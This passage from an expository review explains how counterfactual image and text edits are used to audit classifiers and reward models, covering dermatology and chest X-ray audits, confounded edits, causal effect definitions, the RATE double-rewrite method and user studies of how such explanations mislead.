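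A more realistic test used classifiers that separate waterbirds from landbirds. With ordinary training, the relative change for a classifier of water backgrounds was 0.35. A training method that concentrates on the groups with the most errors reduced it to 0.25. For birds shown against the less usual background, this method also raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.69 to 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. Another method intended to have the same benefit did slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures (0.42 and 0.65). The models therefore rank in the same order on relative change and accuracy, though there were only three of them.

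The classifiers that describe the change can also rely on shortcuts. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give low scores to pictures of beaches. A counterfactual that moves a cow to a beach would lower both scores, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the cow classifier associates cows with chickens. They suggest training several classifiers for each attribute on different data. Even then, the method can report only attributes that have a classifier.

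### Asking dermatologists what changed

In DeGrave and colleagues' skin cancer audit, experts described the changes in their own words, so the audit could reveal attributes that nobody had listed. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), presents the procedure as a general auditing framework.

Two of the five classifiers, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. Two others, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), were phone apps, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was the rebuilt competition winner. For each classifier, the team trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on clinical photographs, ten in all. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

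DeGrave and colleagues modified Progressive Exaggeration so that the discriminator compares each generated image with real photographs of any score, not only those with similar scores, and therefore judges only realism. They argue that every attribute that differs between the benign and malignant versions can therefore be taken as important to the classifier. The modification removes one reason for irrelevant changes, but a generator could still alter two attributes together because they usually occur together in photographs.

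As a further safeguard, the reviewers compared two generated versions instead of a generated image and the original. If a generator blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so the reviewers won't mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

The team then kept only images whose two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and two dermatologists rejected any with visible artifacts. To make the classifiers comparable, the team kept a photograph only if its versions passed for all five. This left 92 clinical photographs from a collection of 889, and the team used a similar number of dermoscopic images, 100. The findings therefore describe images that all the generators could edit convincingly, and these may not be typical.

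With five classifiers, the 192 photographs gave 960 pairs. The dermatologists saw them in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was which. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences and their directions. Each dermatologist described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into standard terms. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could select from these terms and add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one person about 24 hours.

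For each classifier, the team calculated the share of pairs in which an attribute was stronger in the malignant version and the share in which it was stronger in the benign one, averaging the two dermatologists' answers. They assigned the attribute a direction only if one share was more than twice the other. For example, if the benign version was pinker in 30% of pairs and the malignant version in 12%, pinkness would count as benign. If the shares were 30% and 20%, it would have no direction.

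### What the audit found

The table gives some of the main results.

| Attribute | Classifiers | Version in which it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | All five | Usually malignant |
| Irregular network of pigment lines (dermoscopic images) | DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD | Malignant |
| More prominent skin grooves | Scanoma, ModelDerm | Benign |
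| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Several | Depended on the classifier |
| Redness of the surrounding skin | Several | Depended on the classifier and the kind of image |
| Darker surrounding skin (clinical photographs) | All five, most often SIIM-ISIC | Malignant |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The lesion features associated with each classifier's output were largely similar across classifiers and consistent with dermatology textbooks, but the associations with the surrounding skin varied much more. We would expect this if the classifiers had learned about lesions from the disease and about backgrounds from quirks in their training photographs. However, the classifiers also differed in design, and the audit could not separate the effect of design from that of the photographs.

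Some attributes were prominent for only one or two classifiers. SIIM-ISIC's pairs differed most often in a blue-white veil, a haze over the lesion that dermatologists consider a specific sign of melanoma. SIIM-ISIC was also the only classifier whose pairs highlighted overall darkness and cooler colours. The lists also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma had classified one harmless lesion as malignant, and the benign version of the photograph had lighter pigment in the lesion and more prominent grooves in the surrounding skin.

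The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifier about which version looked more like melanoma, but for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, they agreed less often than chance would predict. They agreed most often with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can therefore respond to image changes as an expert would and still make more mistakes than other classifiers.

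When the team retrained generators from scratch, the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions. The findings were therefore not an accident of one training run, but they could still reflect a weakness in the method, which would recur in every run.

### Testing the colour effect directly

The colour test measured the effect of one item on the dermatologists' list. DeGrave and colleagues converted each of the 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that represents lightness separately from tint. They kept the lightness constant and shifted the tint by 20 units in many directions around the colour circle. The change was large enough to see, but the images still looked plausible. For each direction, they averaged the change in each classifier's output.

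The test confirmed that a pink tint moves the predictions of DeepDerm and Scanoma in opposite directions. It also supported the team's interpretation of the attribute. Cameras make almost the same adjustment when they correct for the colour of the light, so differences in lighting or camera settings could plausibly affect a classifier in the same way. The test shifted every image by the same amount, so the averages can be compared between classifiers, unlike the dermatologists' counts.

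Those counts depend on how many images an attribute applies to, as well as how strongly it affects the output. Suppose that surgical stitches change the output by 0.4 but appear in 2% of photographs, while a tint changes it by 0.05 and can be applied to any photograph. Tint would probably dominate the counterfactuals, even though stitches have eight times the effect where they occur. The counts also depend on what the generator can easily draw. DeGrave and colleagues' generators resembled a type that struggles with large changes of shape, so they may rarely have altered the size of a lesion. The absence of size changes from a set of counterfactuals would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier ignores lesion size. Finally, the counts depend on what people notice, and they may miss a faint change that has a large effect on the output. The two dermatologists typically agreed on whether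 an attribute was present and on its direction, but the frequencies they recorded did not match closely.

A control group would help with the last two problems. An auditor could mix in pairs of generated images that receive the same score from the classifier. If reviewers reported a pinker background in 15% of those pairs, she would know that a rate of 20% in the counterfactual pairs meant little.

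### When experts lack a word

Letting reviewers describe changes in their own words widens the list of possible attributes, but only to things they can see and name. Classifiers can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example, but ophthalmologists have struggled to say how. A dermoscopy specialist may also look first for the patterns she learned in training and miss a change in the corner of the image. Grouping the terms also involves judgment, and another team might have split "darker pigmentation" into several attributes or merged "redness" with "pinker skin".

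Reviewers from different fields can make an attribute's name more precise. In Lang and Cole-Lewis' study, the engineers called one attribute "eye makeup", and the wider panel narrowed this to the thickness and density of black eyeliner. The narrower name is easier to test and raises the question of whether the result would hold for other colours of eyeliner or for people with darker skin.

A name can also cover several changes. In the skin cancer audit, "darker background skin" sometimes meant a dark rim that made the lesion look larger, sometimes a deeper shadow, and sometimes darker skin across the whole photograph. The last was especially common in the malignant versions for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. It could represent a darker skin tone, dimmer light or a different camera exposure, and the generators may have merged all three. DeGrave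 and colleagues could not tell from the images which one the classifier was using.

Either explanation could mean worse results for people with dark skin. If the classifier responds to skin tone itself, it may call their harmless lesions malignant more often. If it responds to exposure, the effect could be similar, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin better than dark skin. The colour test could not distinguish between these explanations because it left lightness unchanged. The team also changed the brightness of the images, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method used.

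## Separating an attribute from what varies with it

An attribute can look important because of something else that varies with it. In a set of eye photographs, most of the people wearing eyeliner may be women, whose blood also differs from men's. An edit that adds a smile to a face may also add lipstick, because the two often occur together in the photographs used to train the generator. Readers may also wrongly assume that whatever changes a prediction would change the outcome in real life. Collecting more counterfactuals does not correct any of these problems.

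### Associations in eight medical classifiers

Lang and Cole-Lewis' team searched for attributes in eight classifiers. Three used photographs of the front of the eye, three used photographs of the retina, and two used chest X-rays. The table lists the main changes that raised each prediction and how a panel of experts interpreted them.

| Prediction | Changes that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
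|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens; dimmer reflection from the retina | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign of anaemia |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounded by sex |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a gland disease that is common in diabetes |
| High blood sugar | Thinner corneal arcus (a pale ring around the cornea) | Probably an effect of which patients stayed in the data |
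| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research; unexplained |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart; wider central chest | Known signs |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside imaging |
| Black race | More visible bones | Average bone density differs between groups, for unclear reasons |
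| Black race | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Probably confounded |

The known signs are useful as controls. Doctors diagnose cataracts partly from the spokes, so a search that missed them would not deserve much trust. Six of the eight classifiers also predicted the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60, which gave the team an additional check on the less expected attributes. After choosing attributes by their effect on the main prediction, the team measured how each one changed these extra predictions. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin and also the predicted chance that the patient was female.

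Eyeliner could become a clue to low haemoglobin in a hypothetical clinic where 12% of the 1,000 women and 4% of the 1,000 men have low haemoglobin. Half the women and none of the men wear eyeliner, and among the women, wearing it is unrelated to haemoglobin. The rate of low haemoglobin is 12% among people with eyeliner. Of the 1,500 people without it, 60 women and 40 men have low haemoglobin, a rate of 6.7%. A classifier that can't determine a patient's sex with certainty from the rest of the photograph can therefore improve its predictions by using eyeliner.

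The claim about the model holds for eyeliner if the edit changed nothing else important. The claim about the training data is probably true, but the team inferred it from eyeliner's link with sex and did not report counting eyeliner in the photographs. In the world, eyeliner probably is associated with low haemoglobin wherever women wear it more than men do, but removing it would not change anyone's haemoglobin level. The panel suggested repeating the analysis separately for each sex. If eyeliner still predicted low haemoglobin among women of similar age, sex could not be the whole explanation.

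### An association that pointed the wrong way

A thicker corneal arcus lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar and raised the predicted chance that the patient was over 60. The link with age is well known. But long-term blood sugar tends to rise with age, so a thicker arcus should accompany higher blood sugar.

The photographs came from a Los Angeles programme that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The programme refers patients with serious disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Lang and Cole-Lewis' team plotted blood sugar and rates of eye disease against age in the dataset, and the results supported this explanation. This is selection bias rather than confounding, because the misleading pattern comes from which patients stayed in the data and doesn't require a factor that influences both the ring and blood sugar.

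For the arcus, the evidence supports the claims about the model and the training data. If the explanation is right, the claim about the world does not hold, because the association would weaken or reverse among people with diabetes in general. A hospital that used the classifier on patients the programme had referred elsewhere could get falsely reassuring predictions for older people, who are most likely to have an arcus.

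### Darker X-rays and lower collarbones

Darker chest X-rays were more likely to be labeled "abnormal". The published paper describes this attribute as underexposure or low exposure in its abstract and discussion, but refers to overexposed, darker images in its results and supplement. The second description is probably correct, because more exposure darkens X-ray film.

The panel's main explanation was that technicians often X-ray very sick patients in bed with portable equipment, which gives more variable exposure. The claim about the model again holds if the edit changed nothing else. The claim about the training data is plausible but unchecked. This was the only classifier without extra outputs for age or sex, and the team did not break down its training images by type of X-ray. The panel's notes also do not mention a simpler possibility. The training images came from five Indian hospital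 centres and from an American collection with extra abnormal cases. If the American images were also darker, the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart. Outside the training data, dark X-rays may go with illness at hospitals where bedside equipment overexposes images, but the association could disappear with new equipment.

For the classifier that predicts race, the team did publish a breakdown by type of X-ray, and it shows how little a real correlation can explain. The panel had expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, because their hospitalisation rates are higher, but in this dataset bedside X-rays made up 69% of Black patients' images and 76% of White patients' images. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which fits the finding that higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black.

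The figures in the supplement can be used to estimate how well a classifier would do if it used only the type of X-ray. Given one image from a Black patient and one from a patient who is not Black, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The actual classifier ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. The type of X-ray may explain why collarbones affect the prediction, but it can explain very little of the classifier's accuracy. Lang and Cole-Lewis' team also say that the collarbone finding is not yet fully explained.

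### What a panel of experts can settle

The panel for chest X-rays had seven members: a radiologist, two machine learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. Each member saw five animated examples of an attribute, together with the changes in the prediction. The clinicians described what was changing, and the social scientists then added their own notes. Everyone reviewed the notes and relevant literature alone before the group met. Lang and Cole-Lewis describe four categories for the results:

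- a known association
- one that appears in the clinical literature and could justify further statistical work
- a new association that needs investigation
- an association with a strong likelihood of confounding or other bias.

The corneal arcus example shows why it mattered to consult both medical experts and researchers who knew the dataset. When the medical experts first saw the attribute, they did not know which way it moved the prediction. They reasoned that older patients have more arcus and probably worse control of their diabetes, which was sensible but explained the opposite of the association found. The referral explanation came from discussions with the researchers. An auditor can guard against this problem by asking experts to write down the direction they expect before they see the result. If they can explain either direction equally well, their explanation is weak evidence.

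Lang and Cole-Lewis' team say that they did not design the method to assess causality, and that three standard assumptions of causal inference do not hold for it:

- **Consistency:** changing the attribute means one well-defined thing.
- **Exchangeability:** people with and without the attribute are otherwise comparable.
- **Positivity:** every kind of person in the data has some chance of having the attribute and some chance of lacking it.

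The smoking classifier illustrates the last of these. Smoking and cardiovascular disease occur together so often that the panel thought it would be hard to find a dataset of smokers without the disease. Without such a dataset, nobody could tell whether wide retinal veins come from smoking or from the disease.

This disclaimer is about causes in patients. Altering an image is still an experiment on the classifier, but it isolates the effect of the attribute only if the edit changes nothing else.

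### When an edit changes a companion

Suppose that adding a smile raises a classifier's score by 0.05 and adding lipstick raises it by 0.30. The generator adds lipstick in 40% of the edits that should add only a smile. If the two effects add up, the average change in score is

0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.17

The measured effect of 0.17 is more than three times the smile's own effect of 0.05. Using more images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. If the generator had removed lipstick in 40% of the edits, the auditor would have measured 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07 and concluded that smiling lowers the score.

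In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) show a case where editing one attribute also changed another. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, using about 170,000 chest X-rays with written descriptions. When they prompted it to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the patient's pacemaker but left other medical devices in place. The descriptions had only a general term for devices, so the generator must have learned the link with pacemakers from the images. The link makes medical sense, since patients with enlarged hearts often need pacemakers and pacing can itself enlarge the heart. But people also get pacemakers for other reasons, and making the heart smaller in an image doesn't require removing the pacemaker.

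Kumar and colleagues treat this partly as a discovery about the dataset, and it is useful evidence about the training data. But it would spoil a test of a classifier for enlarged hearts, because the auditor could not tell how much of the change in score came from the pacemaker. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect with example images but do not report how often it happened, so nobody could calculate a correction like the one above from their results.

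### Why correlated attributes are hard to edit apart

A generator learns what a change looks like from examples. If 95% of the sevens in its training data are red, it has few pictures to teach it what a seven looks like in another colour. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, measure the problem using mutual information, which is the average over the images of

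log [p(z₁, z₂) / (p(z₁) p(z₂))]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values of two attributes, and p is how often each value or pair of values occurs. The mutual information is zero if the attributes are independent. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes are each present in half of the images. If they match in 60% of images, the mutual information is 0.03 bits, and if they match in 95%, it is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. An auditor with labelled images can calculate this before making any edits to identify which other attributes to watch for.

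Reddy and colleagues prove that their measure of confounding is exactly twice the mutual information. The proof assumes that neither attribute influences the other, so any correlation must come from a shared cause. This assumption fails for pacemakers and enlarged hearts. A high value is still a sign that a generator may change the two attributes together, whatever the reason for the correlation.

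Their remedy is to train the generator on pairs of image sets that differ in only one of the two attributes. To learn how to turn a digit red, the generator compares red sevens with sevens in other colours. Because both sets contain only sevens, changing the shape would not help it move an image from one set to the other. Two additional networks penalise it if the colour stays the same or the shape changes. After training, the generator can also turn other digits red.

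One test of the method used digits whose shape, colour and background matched a fixed combination 95% of the time in the training images but were uncorrelated in the test images. A classifier trained on the original images was right 43% of the time. Adding images from a standard generator lowered this to 31%, while adding the method's images raised it to 92%. In photographs of celebrities, where only about 4% of the men are blond, adding the method's images raised accuracy on blond men from 71% to 80%.

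The fall to 31% shows that images from a generator trained on confounded data can make a classifier less accurate. However, these tests measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images, so they do not show how often a single edit changed only one attribute. The method also needs labels and at least some examples of the rare combination. If every seven were red, there would be no sevens in other colours to compare.

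### Generators that exaggerate

Some generators also change attributes that nobody asked them to change, even when they receive the correct values for those attributes. Diffusion models often use a technique called guidance to make a requested attribute more visible. At each step the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once without any attributes (ε₀) and once with all of them (ε₁). It then uses

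ε = ε₀ + ω(ε₁ − ε₀)

A weight ω above 1 exaggerates the attributes' effect, which helps if the edit would otherwise be too faint. But the same weight applies to every attribute in the list. If an auditor changes a patient's sex in an X-ray that shows a little fluid around the lung, guidance may also strengthen the signs of fluid. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* calls this attribute amplification, a term from earlier work on generators fine-tuned with a separate attribute predictor.

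The paper's solution is to group the attributes and weight each group separately, so that the intended change can have a high weight and the attributes that should stay the same can have a lower one. This requires no retraining, but it can preserve only attributes that the generator receives as labels. The pacemakers had no label, so this method would not have preserved them.

### Defining the effect of one attribute

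An auditor needs a definition of the effect she wants before she can correct a biased measurement. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept C, which can be present (1) or absent (0), on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is an image, and E is an average over the process that generates the images. The term do(C = 1) means setting the concept to 1 within that process, which is different from selecting images in which the concept is already 1.

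In the smile example, suppose that 60% of smiling people in a set of photographs wear lipstick, compared with 20% of the others. If the auditor compares the average scores of smiling and unsmiling faces, she gets a difference of 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.17 again. If she could set whether each person smiled and leave everything else to be determined as usual, lipstick would be equally common in both groups, and the difference would be 0.05. A generator that adds lipstick in 40% of its edits here gives her the same figure as comparing existing photographs.

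The definition assumes that she can intervene in the process that produces the images. She can do this with computer-rendered scenes. For photographs she has to use a generator in place of the real process, which brings back the problem of off-target changes. With text she can ask people to make the edits, as Abraham and colleagues did with restaurant reviews.

She also has to decide how the other attributes should change as a result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) makes this decision explicit with a diagram of which attributes cause which others. The user supplies the diagram, or the software learns part of it from data. The software follows the same three steps as the causal generators described earlier. After changing the chosen attribute, it uses the diagram to work out how the others change, then draws the new image.

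Suppose that ageing a face raises a score by 0.05 through wrinkles, and that grey hair adds 0.30. If the causal diagram has an arrow from age to hair colour and everyone's hair turns grey, the measured effect of age is 0.35. Without the arrow, hair colour stays fixed and the effect is 0.05. Both figures can be correct, because only the first includes the effect of ageing on hair colour, but reporting either without the diagram would be a mistake. If an arrow is missing or reversed, the wrong set of attributes changes along with the one being altered, and an attribute that isn't in the diagram can still change unnoticed.

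### Fixing or measuring the companions

If an auditor knows which other attribute may change along with the one she is testing, she can use a separate classifier to detect it in the edited images and exclude the edits that changed it. For example, if 400 of 1,000 smile edits also add lipstick, and the score changes by an average of 0.05 in the other 600, then 0.05 is her estimate of the smile's effect without added lipstick.

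The accuracy of the answer depends on the classifier that detects the lipstick. If it finds 300 of the 400 cases, the remaining 700 edits include 100 with lipstick, and their average change is 0.05 + 0.30/7, or about 0.09. That is much closer than 0.17 to the true effect of 0.05, but still nearly double it. The people in the remaining edits may also differ from the original group. If she sets aside every X-ray whose edit removed a pacemaker, her result will describe only the remaining patients, most of whom never had one.

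She can also edit the companion by itself. If adding lipstick alone raises the score by 0.30, and lipstick appears in 40% of the smile edits, she can subtract 0.12 from 0.17. This assumes that the two effects add up and that the lipstick edit changes nothing else. Neither approach works for a companion she hasn't thought of, or for one she can neither detect nor change alone, such as the lighting that DeGrave and colleagues could not separate from skin tone.

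### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for text that removes some off-target changes without requiring a list of them. The method is designed for reward models. Developers use these models' scores to train language models, so it matters whether a reward model gives higher scores to, say, long answers for their length alone. Comparing existing long and short answers would confuse length with anything else that differs between them. Asking a large language model to rewrite each answer at a different length avoids this, but the rewriter also tends to correct spelling and tidy formatting.

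RATE therefore uses a second rewrite to reverse the first. Suppose that an answer scores 1.0, a longer rewrite scores 1.5, and a rewrite of that version back to the original length scores 1.3. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.5 for length. But the last version is the same length as the original and scores 0.3 more, so 0.3 of the increase came from the rewriting itself. RATE instead compares the two rewritten versions, which gives an effect of 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2.

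In symbols, let R be the reward and Re(y, w) be answer y rewritten so that the attribute has the value w. For an answer that starts without the attribute, RATE calculates

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

If an answer already has the attribute, the method instead removes it and then restores it. Averaging over all the answers gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also report results for the two groups separately, because making unhelpful answers helpful may change the reward by a different amount from making helpful answers unhelpful.

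RATE was tested on an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typing errors were added only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of existing reviews both became less accurate as the share of misspelled words grew. RATE's estimate, which uses two rewrites, stayed near zero.

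In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's output, which they expected to be close to zero. They varied how strongly length correlated with positive reviews in the test data. The simple comparison's estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and RATE's estimate stayed the same. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the rewriter makes a change that affects the output of the model under study.

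On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. One of the models was a revision of another, meant to reduce several biases, including the one towards length. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it had seemed and that the revision may have begun to penalise complexity. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the evidence for RATE's figures comes from the tests with known or expected answers.

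### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it.

Spelling corrections meet the direction condition if the rewriter makes them every time, so RATE can remove their effect. It cannot remove the effect of a change that comes and goes with the attribute. Suppose the rewriter lengthens answers by adding examples and shortens them by removing examples. The longer version then has examples and the reversed version has none, so RATE counts the value of the examples as an effect of length. Similarly, if the generator added lipstick whenever it added a smile and removed both together, editing twice would still give 0.17.

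The condition that effects add up can fail even when the rewrites have no visible fault. Suppose a reward model scores positive reviews 0.2 higher than negative ones when the spelling is good, and 0.6 higher when it is bad. RATE compares two versions with corrected spelling, so its estimate is 0.2 even if every original review was full of spelling errors. That estimate is correct for well-spelled text, but the effect in the original reviews is 0.6.

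She can look for failures by changing how strongly the attribute correlates with others in her dataset and running RATE again, as in the tests above. If the estimate changes, the errors are not cancelling, but a stable estimate does not prove that they are, because a rewriter that always adds examples to longer answers would bias every dataset by the same amount. She also has to read the rewrites, because instructions as similar as "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional information" measure different attributes. These checks are affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

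### What readers conclude about the world

Even a perfectly isolated effect on a classifier can mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with 93 people in the UK and Ireland in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors, including getting an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse.

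One group was told nothing about AI. Another was told that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group was also given a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants rated from 0 to 100 whether people with the factor tend to earn more, and whether they themselves would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The researchers used the recommendation to measure causal belief, since something like a penthouse can be a good sign of a high salary even though acquiring it is not a good way to get one.

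People who saw the counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups. Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about how to earn more without changing their beliefs about which factors are associated with a high salary. The increase appeared for most factors but was not statistically significant for education and job sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more. The overall effect was fairly small.

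Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. For the group with counterfactuals, it explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Participants saw the warning on its own page and again before the questions. Counterfactuals again raised the recommendation ratings among people who were not warned. People who saw both the counterfactuals and the warning gave lower ratings, which were not significantly different from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

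A short warning can therefore help, at least when people see it repeatedly and answer straight away. The experiments did not test whether the effect lasts, or whether the warning works for subjects less familiar than salaries. They also did not compare counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, so a plain list of important factors might have had a similar effect. The explanations were invented for the study, and each presented a single factor, even one as minor as an office plant, as enough to change the prediction.

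Changing the input does cause the model's output to change, so warning an audit's readers that a counterfactual shows only correlations would understate its findings. A more accurate warning for Tom would say that owning a plant would change the system's prediction but probably not his salary.

People may also overestimate how much counterfactuals help them understand the model. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, 731 people took part in four experiments about drink-driving and chemical safety. They judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones such as "because you asked for a high amount", but counterfactuals did not improve their predictions of the system's decisions any more than causal explanations did.

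## Tests on classifiers whose associations are known

Nobody has a complete list of the attributes a real skin cancer classifier uses, so an auditor can't tell how many of them her counterfactuals have missed. Researchers therefore test counterfactuals on classifiers with a known fault. They add an association to the training data, such as a black dot on most X-rays of sick patients, train a classifier on that data, and check whether counterfactuals reveal the dot.

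A classifier may not learn an association just because it is in the data, so a good test first measures the classifier's reliance on the dot in some other way. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the planted mark to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and recorded the share that moved to the class the mark accompanied in training. They counted the classifier as relying on the mark if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class. A test needs normal classifiers too, because otherwise a method that reported a dot for every classifier would get a perfect score.

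### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

Xing and colleagues used RadCF, their causal generator, to test classifiers that detect effusion. They drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 X-rays from the same pool of patients. The sets differed in how strongly effusion was correlated with the view (whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back). At the lowest level of correlation, 17.9% of back-to-front images and 9.9% of front-to-back images showed an effusion. At the highest level, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%. The team trained classifiers at each level, used RadCF to switch the view of every test image, and counted how often the classifiers' decisions changed.

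Switching the view changed 11% of decisions at the lowest level, rising almost steadily to 47% at the highest. As a control, the team flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images without changing the view. These edits had about the same effect at every level, so a general sensitivity to altered images does not explain the rise.

RadCF's errors are also unlikely to explain the rise, because the same generator edited the images for all ten levels. They could explain part of the 11%, since RadCF sometimes alters the signs of effusion when it changes the view. View and effusion were also somewhat correlated even at the lowest level. An auditor who had only one classifier and found a rate of 11% could conclude little.

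On real images, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with an effusion a higher score than one without. Xing and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals detect a shortcut that standard accuracy measures miss. But the AUC fell as the planted correlation grew, which was a warning sign. At the strongest correlation, a classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.96 on images with the same correlation as its training set. The much lower AUCs observed suggest the correlation was weaker in the test images. An auditor whose test images are as biased as the training data might see a high AUC and no warning, so counterfactuals would be even more useful to her.

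In the same team's separate experiment on repairing such classifiers, switching the view changed 7% of the untreated classifiers' decisions at the lowest level and 59% at the highest. The paper does not explain why these rates differ from 11% and 47%. The 59% is an average over five rounds of training and testing, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so chance could account for the gap at the highest level. The rise in the rate with the planted correlation is therefore better established than the exact rate at any level.

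### Measuring whether a counterfactual alters the planted mark

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, planted the black dot. By their image counts, it appeared in 78% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of healthy ones. They also assembled a set of X-rays in which 91% of patients with an effusion and 9% of healthy patients had a medical device, such as a pacemaker. To measure whether counterfactuals changed the dot or the device, they trained a separate detector d for it and calculated the Spurious Correlation Latching Score:

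SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|

Here x is the original image and x′ is the counterfactual. If the detector gives a 95% probability of a dot before the edit and 10% after it, the score is 0.85. If the counterfactual clears the lungs and leaves the dot in place, the score is close to 0.

The team compared ordinary training with Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group of images the classifier handles worst. Group DRO needs to know which images have the mark. The resulting classifiers did better on sick patients without the mark and healthy patients with it, which is independent evidence that they relied on it less. The latching scores agreed:

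| Training | Dot | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Group DRO | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Counterfactuals for the two kinds of classifier scored nearly the same on standard measures of quality. They changed the classifier's output by similar amounts and looked about as much like the originals.

Most of the difference in scores probably comes from the classifiers. Most healthy patients had no dots, so the generators could have learned to erase them from the data alone, but the generators for the Group DRO classifiers learned from the same images and mostly left the dots in place.

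The score is only as accurate as the detector, and Kumar and colleagues' detector identified dots perfectly but devices less reliably (AUC 0.82). Someone must also name the suspected attribute in advance, as with Cohen and colleagues' relative change.

### When two attributes always go together

In a common test for face classifiers, researchers train a smile classifier on photographs in which, for example, every man is smiling and no woman is, then check whether counterfactuals that change the smile also change the person's apparent sex. Jeanneret and colleagues, who developed DiME, object that the test shows little about how well a method finds shortcuts in real data. The test assumes that only two attributes are correlated and that their correlation is complete. In CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, many attributes are correlated with smiling to different degrees.

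A complete correlation also makes it uncertain what the classifier learned, because the classifier could label every training image correctly by using the smile, the person's sex or both. If a counterfactual changes only the mouth, the method may have missed the shortcut, or the classifier may never have learned it. Running the classifier on real photographs of smiling women and unsmiling men would help to show which.

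Jeanneret and colleagues also criticise a popular measure that counts how many attributes a counterfactual changes and treats fewer as better. A method that revealed five correlated attributes would do worse on it than a method that could edit only the mouth. They propose Correlation Difference instead:

CD = Σₐ |cₐ − cₐᴹ|

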